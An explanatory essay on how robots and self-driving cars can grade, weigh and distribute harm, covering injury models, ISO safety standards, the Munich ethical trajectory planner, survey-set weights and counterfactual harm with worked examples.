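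Geisslinger combines the two methods in his planner for self-driving cars. The designers set a maximum acceptable risk. If at least one path stays within it, the car discards the others and minimises a weighted sum:

cost = (w₁ × risk) + (w₂ × loss of mobility) + (w₃ × discomfort)

In ordinary driving, the car can accept a slightly higher risk to get somewhere, but it stays behind a slow vehicle if overtaking would exceed the risk limit. If every path exceeds the limit, the car ignores mobility and comfort and considers only the risk terms.

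This also lets the robot choose between actions when none is acceptable. If both actions at the hole exceeded the limit, the robot would compare their expected badness and intervene, instead of stopping by default.

The weakness is the abrupt change at the limit. A smoother ride can still count in favour of a riskier path just within the limit, but comfort has no weight just above it.

### Where numbers for injuries come from

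To grade physical injuries, designers can draw on medicine and accident research. Doctors and crash investigators often use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 for a minor injury to 6 for one that is virtually unsurvivable. A person's maximum score, or MAIS, is the grade of their worst injury. The scale only ranks injuries, so a grade 4 injury is worse than a grade 2 injury but not necessarily twice as bad. A robot that multiplied these grades by probabilities would therefore have the same problem as in the example of the hole.

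Geisslinger avoids averaging the grades by using a probability as his measure of harm. His model estimates the chance that a collision causes an injury of MAIS 3 or more, from "serious" upward. It starts with the sudden change in velocity, Δv, that each party undergoes. For a road user A hit by B, with masses m and speeds v, and an angle α between their directions of travel,

Δv of A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

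If a car of 1,500 kg travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary pedestrian of 75 kg, her velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. An S-shaped curve then converts Δv into a probability of serious injury:

harm = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger fitted the constants to American crash reports, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. For people inside a vehicle, the result also depends on which side is hit. In the raw data, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the other side, but only because the driver's seat is occupied more often. He therefore made the two sides symmetrical.

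This measure of harm has only one threshold, MAIS 3. A broken leg and a death can both meet it, and the model separates them only to the extent that more violent crashes are more likely to reach it. Geisslinger assumes that the probability of reaching the threshold rises with severity in general. That is plausible for cars, where higher speeds make both serious injuries and deaths more likely, but it would be less plausible for comparing different kinds of accident, such as a bump and a fall into a hole.

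De Moura and colleagues use a simpler formula, in which harm is the change in velocity multiplied by a number for how vulnerable that type of road user is. They then weight the harm by the probability of each outcome to get an expected harm for each person. Doubling the change in velocity always doubles the harm in their model. It may not on Geisslinger's curve, which is nearly flat at low speeds, steep in the middle and flat again where serious injury is almost certain. So the two models can rank a slow collision that is sure to happen and a small chance of a fast one in opposite orders, even if both fit the accident data reasonably well.

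Both models need changes to suit a slow robot. De Moura and colleagues assume that a pedestrian takes on the car's full speed, which is nearly true when the car is twenty times heavier. A 50 kg robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would change the velocity of a stationary 70 kg person by only about 0.6 metres per second, so their assumption would more than double the effect. Geisslinger's curve never reaches zero, so it gives even the gentlest touch some chance of serious injury. He considers this unimportant for cars, since no collision happens at a Δv of zero, but nearly all of a delivery robot's bumps would have a Δv close to zero.

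For robots that touch people on purpose or at low speed, engineers usually limit both force and pressure, because the same force does more damage through a small area. A force of 50 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres, roughly a padded edge, produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same force through a 0.1-square-centimetre screw head produces 500 newtons per square centimetre. The limits also need to differ between parts of the body, since a push that is harmless to the thigh could injure the throat. Like other limits, these don't help the robot compare two contacts that both exceed them.

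All of these models measure the impact, but much of the harm can come afterwards. A low-speed bump might leave a student annoyed and an 85-year-old with a broken hip. Geisslinger leaves out age and gender because the rules he follows for self-driving cars forbid discrimination on those grounds. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the international standard for service robots, asks readers of several older standards to consider whether the figures in them suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". The two positions are compatible, because a manufacturer can make every robot in a care home gentler without letting any robot choose to hit the younger of two people.

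### How safety standards combine severity and probability

Safety standards already require manufacturers to consider both the severity and the probability of harm. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, these two factors determine the risk from a hazard. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether people can get out of the way. The current edition, ISO (2010), covers these "elements of risk" under risk estimation. A replacement is in preparation, and the German standards institute opened a new draft, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), for public comment until 14 September 2026.

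The standard doesn't impose a single formula. Guidance on applying it, published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery*, describes various methods and tools for each step. A widely used one is the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, a standard for the parts of control systems that keep people safe. Designers answer three questions, each with two possible answers:

- Would the injury be slight and normally heal, or would it be permanent or fatal?
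- Are people exposed to the hazard rarely or often?
- Can they usually avoid the harm, or hardly ever?

The answers determine a performance level from a to e, which sets how reliable the safety function, such as an emergency brake, has to be. Slight injuries lead to levels a to c and serious ones to levels c to e. A slight injury that threatens people constantly and is hard to avoid gets the same level, c, as a serious one that threatens them rarely and is usually avoidable. At that level, higher likelihood offsets lower severity, even though the graph doesn't multiply the two.

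ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, follows the approach of ISO 13849. Its 2024 draft has separate clauses on determining severity, probability of occurrence and the possibility of avoidance. ISO's *Robotics* lists the replacement for the 2014 edition as a final draft awaiting approval. The 2024 draft excludes robots faster than 20 km/h and sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic, so it wouldn't fully cover a delivery robot that crosses streets.

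According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, lists safety-related control functions with a default performance level for each. Designers can either accept the default or carry out a detailed risk assessment. The previous edition required level d for all these functions. Validas, a company that helps manufacturers comply, describes formulas that determine an application's risk from severity and exposure. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the new edition also includes the requirements for robots that work alongside people.

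The 2025 edition also sorts robots by how much physical harm they could do. Freda and Pera (2025) explain that a robot's class depends on the maximum capability of its arm, regardless of any limits its safety functions impose. The severity estimate therefore doesn't depend on software that might fail. Small robots get some allowances, which apply below 10 kg, 250 millimetres per second and 50 newtons, according to ELE Times. A 10 kg arm moving at that speed has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of a one-kilogram bag dropped from three centimetres.

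People make these assessments while designing the robot and its workplace. The assessments can show how reliable the brakes must be, given what the robot might hit, but they don't rank the robot's possible movements at a given moment. They also concentrate on hazards that come from the machine. The hole in the worked case is in the street, so a manufacturer could do everything the risk graph requires and still not know whether the robot should bump someone to keep her from falling in.

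### Harms without injury

A robot can harm someone's wellbeing without physically injuring them. A home robot might show a stranger a video of its owner undressing, lift a patient as if she were an object, or lead a lonely person to believe that it loves him. The British standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and application of robots, extends the engineering idea of a hazard to such cases and calls them ethical hazards. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 also has clauses on mental stress and data privacy, although its scope is "limited primarily to human safety".

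These hazards are harder to grade than to list. Crash databases don't measure how bad it is to lose one's privacy, and the robot also has to predict when the harm will happen. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* suggests that simulating how information spreads may be enough to estimate privacy risks on social media, but probably not among a family and its health workers, where much depends on who already knows what. A robot might therefore need several kinds of evidence, including what people say they want. In the paper's example, a home robot whose owner smokes could check that he knows the dangers and, if he does, leave him alone from then on.

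Context matters more for these harms than for injuries. A broken arm is bad wherever it happens. Telling a nurse that a patient has fallen may be helpful, but telling his neighbours breaches his privacy. Dennis and colleagues say that giving each outcome a fixed severity is too simple for home robots that must balance privacy against the need to report problems. Designers could describe the outcomes more finely, as "a nurse learns of the fall" and "a neighbour learns of the fall", but the list would grow with every new situation.

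Even a small grade for such a harm can change what a robot does. At the hole, the robot bumps the person without asking her. If designers think this indignity adds more than 1 to the badness of the bump, the severity rises from 4 to above 5 and the robot stands still instead. Someone who thinks avoiding an injury is worth almost any indignity would object to adding indignity and injury together in this way.

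GenEth, a system by Anderson and Anderson, scores each option separately on several ethical features, such as harm to a patient or respect for her autonomy, and calculates the difference between two options on each feature. A learned principle then determines which option the combination of differences favours. For example, it might prefer an action that is much worse for privacy if the alternative is even slightly worse for the patient's safety. The program generalised this principle from professional ethicists' judgements on sample cases. The researchers later used the system to control a simulated NAO robot that chose between six actions, such as recharging, reminding a patient to take medicine and notifying an overseer.

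GenEth can also explain its choice by showing how the options compared on each feature, which a single total would hide. But someone still has to decide that one action scores −2 on privacy and another −1 on safety. The principle is also only as good as the ethicists' judgements and the cases they considered.

### Who sets the grades

In Winfield's experiments, the researchers chose the grades themselves, which is reasonable for toy robots in a laboratory. But people on a pavement have had no say in how a company's engineers grade their injuries. Standards committees involve more parties, but the standards they write can define key terms vaguely. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 defines a hazardous force as one that creates an unacceptable risk, without settling what is acceptable. France objected to a similar vagueness in the revision of ISO 12100. *ISO 12100 evolution and conflict with regulation*,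 a set of slides from April 2026, calls the draft's definition of tolerable risk "too vague and subjective" unless the standard links it to the risk that remains after protective measures, and warns that manufacturers might otherwise feel free to accept risks they could have reduced.

Another possibility is to ask the public, as Geisslinger did in an online survey to set the weights in his planner. Each of the nine questions showed two options, and each option gave a probability of collision and a level of harm between 0 and 1 for each of two people. Participants answered as observers with no stake in the outcome and chose the option they found morally better. Their choices were meant to show how much weight they gave to low total risk, equal risk for everyone, and avoiding the worst possible harm.

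The weights are inferred from the survey choices. In one question, both options had the same total risk, but option A was 0.4 worse on equality and 0.4 better on the worst possible harm. Someone who chose A must give more weight to avoiding the worst harm than to equality. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and after nine answers only a small range is left. If the answers contradict each other, a program finds the weights that come closest to fitting them all.

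Geisslinger excluded participants who had answered any question in under two seconds, which left 247 of the original 273. The average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst possible harm and 11.7% for equality. For 80.6% of the participants, some combination of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. This is good evidence that most people's choices followed some consistent weighing of the three.

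The survey is weaker evidence for the particular weights. The participants came mainly through social media, 80% were men, and most were young and lived in or came from Germany. They also disagreed a great deal, with the weight on the worst possible harm varying by about 85 percentage points. The planner uses the average weights, which may match the views of few participants. The three considerations poorly explained the answers of about 12% of participants, none of whom replied when asked how they had decided.

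The survey also relied on the harm levels without testing them. Participants read that 1 meant the greatest possible injury, so they presumably took 0.6 to mean a fairly bad one. In the planner, 0.6 means a 60% chance of a serious injury. Someone who would accept a moderate injury that was certain to prevent a worse one might not accept a 60% chance of a serious one.

A survey about the hole could measure the severities directly by having people choose between a certain bump and a chance of a fall. The questions would have to describe the fall, since people can't compare a bump with "10". Asking the same people again with different probabilities would test the grades. Someone who grades a bump at 4 and a fall at 10 should prefer a certain bump to a 50% chance of a fall, and a 20% chance of a bump to a 10% chance of a fall. If many people have only one of these preferences, a single severity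 number doesn't describe what they care about.

Designers can also work out how much of the disagreement matters by changing each grade until the robot's choice changes. In the hole example, the choice changes when the grade for a bump reaches 5. If the people consulted all grade it between 1 and 4, they don't need to agree on a number, because the robot intervenes at any grade in that range. If they are split between 4 and 6, averaging their answers gives 5, which makes the options tie and leaves the robot no basis for choosing.

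## Dividing risk among people

Even if everyone agreed on the grades, expected badness would still leave out who bears the risk. Suppose a delivery robot can turn a corner in two ways. On path A, it has a 2% chance of knocking over one pedestrian and puts nobody else at risk. On path B, it keeps clear of her but has a 0.4% chance of knocking over each of five other people. If a fall has a severity of 10, the expected badness is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 on path A and 5 × 0.004 × 10 = 0.2 on path B, so a robot judging only by expected badness has no reason to prefer either. If the pedestrian's risk fell to 1.9%, the robot would always choose path A.

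She could object that she carries the whole risk so that five others carry none. If the robot makes this turn every morning and meets the same people, then over a hundred mornings path A gives her an 87% chance of at least one fall, while path B gives each of the five a 33% chance. A defender of the sum can reply that everyone's injuries count equally, and that if the six people regularly swap places, each faces the same average risk on either path. That is a good reply when they do, but someone who works at that corner can't swap places with the others.

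### The Munich planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner for self-driving cars that considers each person's share of the risk as well as the total. Geisslinger's later dissertation develops the same planner. It repeats four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths from the car's current position and speed. For each path, it estimates a separate risk to every road user, which is the collision probability times the harm on its injury scale from 0 to 1. The risks at successive moments aren't independent, so it keeps the highest value along the path instead of adding them up.
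2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and then starts again.

The part of the cost that concerns risk is

risk cost = (w_B × J_B) + (w_E × J_E) + (w_M × J_M) − (w_B × J_R)

where each w is a weight and each J expresses an ethical principle. R_i is the risk to person i, H_i is the harm a collision would do to that person, and n is the number of road users.

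- Lowest overall risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n, the average risk.
- Equal treatment: J_E = the sum of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of people, divided by the number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2.
- Priority for the worst-off: J_M = (the largest H_i)^γ, where γ is at least 1. This term ignores probability.
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + r_nR_n, where r_i is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 for how far person i is responsible for the danger.

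The fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, works through the sorting in step 2.

At the corner, n is 6. Suppose any collision would do a harm of 0.5 and nobody is responsible for the danger.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the lone pedestrian | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0 |
| Risk to each of the other five | 0 | 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002 |
| Average risk, J_B | 0.01 / 6 = 0.0017 | 0.01 / 6 = 0.0017 |
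| Inequality, J_E | 0.05 / 15 = 0.0033 | 0.01 / 15 = 0.0007 |
| Worst harm, J_M (with γ = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The planner chooses path B because its risks are more equal. How much extra risk it accepts for more equality depends on the weights. If overall risk and equality have the same weight, it chooses path B until each of the five people has a 0.86% chance of a collision, which more than doubles the expected number of people hit. With the average weights from Geisslinger's survey, it switches to path A at about 0.53%.

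The equality term can also make the planner choose a path that helps nobody. Suppose two road users have risks of 0.010 and 0.002. With equal weights, the first two terms add up to 0.006 + 0.008 = 0.014. If another path raises the lower risk to 0.006 and changes nothing else, they add up to 0.008 + 0.004 = 0.012. The planner would take that path, although it makes one person worse off and nobody better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The survey weights avoid the problem here because they give overall risk much more weight than equality.

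The term for the worst-off has the opposite weakness. It can't distinguish path A from path B, because the worst possible harm is 0.5 on both, but it can easily outweigh the other terms. With equal weights and γ = 1, a path with a worst harm of 0.49 would be chosen over both, even if a collision were several times as likely. Raising γ to 10 shrinks the term to about 0.001, so γ matters as much as the weights do.

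The planner gives less weight to a person's risk if she helped to create it. Geisslinger and colleagues treat a person as partly responsible if she broke traffic rules, was driving a heavy vehicle, or had room to avoid the collision, as when one car runs into another from behind. They hope this will discourage pedestrians who know that automated cars will stop from stepping in front of them. They acknowledge that the planner can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

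The printed formula for responsibility seems to contain an error. It divides the average risk by n but not the responsibility term, so the planner can subtract more for a person than it added. If the pedestrian at the corner had r = 0.5, the formula would subtract 0.005 from the cost of path A, and the planner would put the whole risk on her. Dividing the responsibility term by n as well reduces the subtraction to 0.0008, and the planner still chooses path B. This correction fits the paper's stated aim that the planner should never raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

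The planner applies the maximum acceptable risk to each person separately, but combines the car's own risks from different collisions. A limit of 0.005 would exclude path A and allow path B. It would also allow a path that put a risk of 0.004 on each of 500 people, and Huemer objects to per-person limits for this reason. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the limit open because they think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility. The safety of human drivers gives a first indication, but they expect people to demand greater safety from automated cars.

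### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three on 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing motion planners. The scenarios were set in cities and on country roads and motorways in several parts of the world. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The ethical planner weighted all its principles equally except responsibility, which the researchers left out because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car.

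Most risks were close to zero under every planner, so the comparison used the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to others were significantly lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. These vulnerable road users still faced higher risks than the car did, because a collision hurts them more. IEAI, the Munich ethics institute that helped fund the work, says the study found higher risks for cyclists when cars drive selfishly.

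The simulated accidents only partly support this. Total harm to road users other than the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, although the estimated risks to them had been lower under the ethical one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The risk comparison also uses the same estimates that the planner was built to minimise. So the study shows that the planner can redistribute estimated risk without making the car much worse off, but not that fewer cyclists would be injured.

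In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich, where the group works, announced that it would test the software in street traffic on its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023). Anyone can download the code. According to the instructions in TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, evaluating the 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten running in parallel, or roughly 14 minutes each. This is research code that also writes large log files, but a robot on a pavement would need much faster code.

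### Whose view of the risk

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner soon after its publication, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. The principles do conflict, as the example with two road users shows. This doesn't defeat the planner, since the weights exist to settle such conflicts, but it means that much of the ethical judgement is made in setting the weights. The objection about context seems harder to answer, because priority for the worst-off comes from John Rawls, who proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, not for immediate decisions about who faces a collision.

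Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection that the planner considers risk only from the car's point of view. Two road users can face different risks from the same encounter, either because a collision would hurt one of them more or because one is less able to predict what the other will do. A car that cuts in from a driver's blind spot may be able to predict exactly where both vehicles are going, while the driver can't. The criticism seems unfair about severity, because the Munich injury model calculates each party's harm separately, based on mass and protection. It is right about uncertainty, because the planner estimates the car's uncertainty about other people but not their uncertainty about the car.

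To include this, Tolksdorf and colleagues calculate two risk scores for each path, one from the car's perspective and one from everyone else's. An egoistic car minimises only its own score, an altruistic car minimises only the others' score, and a collective car minimises the average of the two. All three also try to make progress. The researchers ran 683 simulated scenarios, mostly at T-junctions, and repeated the collective and altruistic runs with low, moderate and high levels of uncertainty about the car. They set these levels by hand because there are hardly any models yet of what other road users expect a car to do.

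Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car raised its own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic car did worst overall because it took on a lot of risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective car did. The collective car also adapted to whether other drivers could anticipate its movements. In one scenario, it merged into a narrow gap when they could, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a wider one.

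These percentages again measure estimated risk. The simulated drivers never reacted to the car, so an unexpected manoeuvre couldn't make them swerve or brake, which is presumably the main way surprise causes harm. The idea would still suit a delivery robot. A robot coming up behind someone wearing headphones can track her position well, but she doesn't know it is there.

### When every option ends in a collision

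The Munich planner applies its principles all the time. The car designed by de Moura and colleagues uses ethical rules only when it predicts that every available action will cause a collision. Until then, an ordinary planner drives, weighing progress, traffic rules and distance from others. The researchers tried three policies for the emergency, each in a separate run:

- The utilitarian policy minimises the total expected harm.
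- The contractarian policy, based on Rawls, finds the action that spreads expected harm most evenly. It then reduces the largest individual harm as far as it can without increasing anyone else's.
- The egalitarian policy multiplies each person's expected harm by its variance, so that large differences cost more, and minimises the sum.

In the test, two pedestrians stepped into the road and the car swerved into the opposite lane. The researchers then suddenly moved an oncoming vehicle into its path. The car could hit the vehicle, the pedestrians or a barrier. It hit a pedestrian under all three policies, at 3.1 metres per second with the utilitarian policy, 4.0 with the contractarian and 4.5 with the egalitarian.

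The egalitarian result is a case of levelling down. The policy chose an action expected to hit both pedestrians, with a total harm of about 10.8. Another action would have hit only one, with a total of about 5.8, but the policy rated it worse because the harms were less equal. De Moura and colleagues admit that this policy had worse consequences than the other two and suggest that a different formula might work better.

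The agreement between the policies is also less informative than it seems, because the injury model mattered more in this case than the choice between moral theories. The speeds were too low for the fatality data to distinguish between road users, so the researchers gave everyone the same vulnerability. A pedestrian struck at 4 metres per second therefore counted as less badly harmed than a driver whose car changed speed by 7 metres per second. If the pedestrians had counted as about 2.4 times as vulnerable as the people in the vehicles, the utilitarian policy would have hit the other vehicle instead.

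### Why harms may not simply add up

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, give several reasons not to judge a policy only by the sum of everyone's expected harm. One is that the sum doesn't show whether the risk is concentrated on a single person. A policy certain to harm one named person has the same total expected harm as a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of that harm. They cite psychological research in which people found it particularly troubling to single out one victim.

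One proposed solution, which they take from Heidari and colleagues, is to transform each probability before adding. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each person suffers one unit of harm, the total becomes

w(p₁) + w(p₂) + … + w(p_n)

where w is a weighting function. Whether this protects the lone pedestrian depends on the function. If w squares each probability, path A scores 0.0004 and path B scores 0.00008, so the robot spreads the risk. But Heidari and colleagues use a function that exaggerates small probabilities, as people often do. With a square root, which has this effect, path A scores 0.14 and path B scores 0.32, and the robot puts the whole risk on her.

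Another concern is harm concentrated in one group. Suppose two policies each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000 by the same amount, but one harms people at random and the other harms only members of a poor minority. Most people would judge the two policies very differently. Beckers and colleagues suggest listing in advance the groups that need protection. The robot would sum the harm as usual, then add a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeded the average for everyone by more than β.

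A group can consist of one person. On path A, the pedestrian's expected harm of 0.01 exceeds the average of 0.0017 by 0.0083. On path B, the five exceed the average by only 0.0003. With β = 0.005, only path A incurs the penalty. However, the penalty doesn't grow with the excess, and if every option incurs it, the robot again compares only sums.

A robot that checks one movement at a time would also miss many unfair patterns. If a fleet always takes its shortcuts through the same neighbourhood, or its sensors often misjudge people in wheelchairs, every movement may look acceptable while one group suffers most of the injuries. The company would have to check its records for such patterns.

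The remaining reason Beckers and colleagues give concerns very small probabilities. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million chance of a fatal accident per trip, and driving 20% slower halves it. They value a quick trip at 1, a slower one at 0.9 and death at −1,000,000. Slowing down therefore gains 0.5 in expected value from the lower risk of death and loses about 0.1 from the longer trip, yet most people prefer to drive at the limit. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by treating the chance of death as zero.

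Beckers and colleagues apply the same idea to a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Many people think that one premature death is worse than five million headaches. They also think it is better for five million people to drive out for headache tablets, each with a one in a million risk of death, than to keep their headaches. But they think that exposing five million people to a poisonous gas with the same risk is worse than one death. These judgements seem to form a circle. According to Beckers and colleagues, there is no circle, because people round the familiar risk of driving down to zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas.

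People may well think this way, but that is a poor reason to build a robot that does. A risk of one in a million to each of five million people means about five deaths, whatever the source. Beckers and colleagues themselves mention that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which significantly increased road deaths. The objections about concentration and groups, however, don't depend on anyone misjudging a probability. The lone pedestrian who knows that her risk is exactly 2% can still object to bearing all of it.

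### Dilemmas or everyday traffic

Researchers disagree about which cases the ethics of automated vehicles should focus on. Paulo and Kirchmair defend the study of dilemmas in a 2025 book, arguing that people must decide whom a car should save when it can't save everyone. *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's 2025 review of the book, describes their main cases. They think a car may swerve toward one person to avoid killing several. In another case, an empty car with failed brakes is about to kill five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small automated car with one passenger into its path. They think this would be wrong, although it would also kill one person to save five.

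The best argument for studying such cases is that the car will do something in them anyway. De Moura and colleagues point out that if nobody plans for them, the car will apply criteria meant for ordinary driving, with results that may be impossible to justify. The case of the small car also shows that formulas for distributing risk leave out how a plan uses people. The Munich planner would record the passenger's risk as it records everyone else's, with no indication that the plan uses him as a barrier.

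Krügel and Uhl argue that everyday driving involves both the chance of a collision and the question of who would get hurt. In studies of dilemmas, the collision is certain and the only question is who gets hurt, while engineers often minimise the chance of a collision and ignore who would get hurt. Geisslinger gives the example of a car between a truck and a cyclist. Moving toward the cyclist puts more risk on him, and moving toward the truck puts more risk on the people in the car. No position is neutral, and braking doesn't remove the choice. A shift of a few centimetres hardly matters on one trip, but over millions of trips it affects how many cyclists get hurt.

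People's answers also seem to depend on the question. Earlier studies of dilemmas found that people wanted to ride in cars that protected their passengers whatever the harm to others. Krügel and Uhl's participants accepted extra risk even when they imagined being passengers, perhaps because the risk was small. Designers therefore can't assume that answers about certain death also apply to choosing a lane position.

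Hölzer thinks the book overestimates what automated cars can do and recommends braking, not swerving, as the default in a crash. He also warns that a system with fewer crashes overall could still shift harm from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists. That is a reason to study how everyday driving distributes risk, whatever one thinks of crash dilemmas. Braking is a sensible default when the vehicle itself is the danger, but not when the danger is something else, such as a hole.

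Everyday traffic seems a better guide than dilemmas to where most of the harm will come from, because a planner divides risk among people on every trip and may never meet a true dilemma. But the distinctions that dilemmas bring out still matter, such as the one between redirecting a danger and using someone to stop it. They are hard to transfer to a machine. A trolley stays on its track unless someone pulls the switch, but Geisslinger points out that an automated vehicle has no initial setting and computes every path it might take. Its designers would have to choose which of those paths counts as not intervening.

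## Harm as something the robot causes

Designers need to decide which path counts as not intervening only if it matters who or what causes an injury. The severity table records only what the person suffers, but on the leading philosophical account, the robot harms her only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On this account, a robot that bumps a person who was about to fall anyway hasn't harmed her overall, but it has harmed her if she was about to look down and stop. The two bumps may be identical, so the robot has to estimate what would have happened without the bump.

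### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula. Its main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. With either treatment 80% survive, so the two are equal under a rule based only on survival. According to the paper, doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because everyone who dies after it would also have died without it.

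Counterfactual harm is how much worse off a person is than she would have been under a default action. In a model of two medical treatments, the default is no treatment. Half of the patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to treatment 2, and these traits are independent. Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients (0.5 × 0.2) who are both robust and allergic. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because a robust patient survives whether or not the drug works.

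| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Live only because of the treatment (benefit) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Die only because of the treatment (harm) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

### Benefit, harm and harm aversion

When outcomes have severities, the sizes of the differences count too. For one person,

harm = severity under the chosen action − severity under the default action

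if this is positive, and 0 otherwise. Benefit is the same difference the other way round, and again 0 if it would be negative. To get the expected harm before acting, the robot averages over every pair of outcomes, one for each action, weighted by the probability of that pair.

Richens and colleagues work with utility, which is higher for better outcomes. At the hole, the utility of an outcome is minus its severity. They prove that

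expected utility of an action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

An agent that maximises expected utility therefore accepts any amount of extra harm in return for slightly more extra benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues replace the utility U with a harm-penalised utility:

U − λh

Here h is the harm and λ is the agent's harm aversion. With λ = 0, this is ordinary expected utility. With a positive λ, the agent departs from the default only if the expected benefit is more than (1 + λ) times the expected harm. For any positive λ, the agent prefers treatment 1 to treatment 2.

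Harm aversion differs from caution about risk. In another example, Alice has made an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variance never makes the trade, however cautious it is, and cancels the investment if it is cautious enough. It penalises swings in the market as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade, which can't leave Alice worse off, if λ is above about 12. Below that, it also multiplies by 20.

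Avoiding harm can mean giving up very little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their measure of harm to a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, based on data from clinical trials. A dose slightly lower than the one that gave the largest average improvement reduced expected harm by 90% and the improvement by only 2%.

### The hole, with standing still as the default

The table for the worked case gives the probability of each outcome under each action. Calculating harm also requires information about how the outcomes under different actions are related, such as whether a person who falls when the robot steps in would have fallen anyway.

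The first assumption is that the result of the robot stepping in is independent of whether she would have fallen. The alternative is complete overlap, in which everyone who falls or stays unhurt after the robot steps in would have done the same without it.

| If the robot stands still | If it steps in | Effect of stepping in | Probability if independent | Probability with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
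| Unhurt | Unhurt | None | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Unhurt | Bumped | Harm of 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Unhurt | Falls | Harm of 10 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Falls | Unhurt | Benefit of 10 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Falls | Bumped | Benefit of 6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Falls | Falls | None | 0.025 | 0.05 |

If the results are independent, the expected harm is (0.45 × 4) + (0.025 × 10) = 2.05 and the expected benefit is (0.45 × 6) + (0.025 × 10) = 2.95. If they overlap, the expected harm is 1.8 and the expected benefit is 2.7. In both cases, benefit minus harm is 0.9, the same as the difference in expected badness between the two actions (5.0 − 4.1).

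A harm-averse robot can nevertheless choose differently depending on whether the results are independent or overlap. With λ = 0.45, it steps in only if the benefit is more than 1.45 times the harm. The ratio is about 1.44 if the results are independent, so the robot stands still, and 1.5 if they overlap, so it steps in. Each action has the same chances of a bump and a fall in both cases, so knowing those chances exactly would not be enough to determine the choice.

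A very harm-averse robot behaves much like one that must never touch a person, except when she is certain to fall if the robot stands still. Stepping in then can't make her worse off, so the harm is 0 and the robot steps in however large λ is. When a fall is less than certain, the chance of a fall above which the robot steps in rises with λ. If the results are independent, this threshold is 0.41 with λ = 0, 0.58 with λ = 1 and 0.88 with λ = 10.

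### Why scoring outcomes isn't enough

Richens and colleagues prove that no way of scoring outcomes can safely replace these comparisons in all circumstances, even one that counts a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. Their theorem covers any objective that averages a score for the action, the situation and the outcome, including expected badness and the rewards used in standard machine learning.

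They call an action "strictly harmful" if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. In plainer terms, the harm is needless. The theorem has these conditions:

- The agent can choose between the default action and at least two others.
- For any two of these actions, the best possible result of one is better than the worst possible result of the other. Otherwise the agent wouldn't need to know what its actions lead to.
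- The way in which actions lead to outcomes may change, while the objective stays the same.

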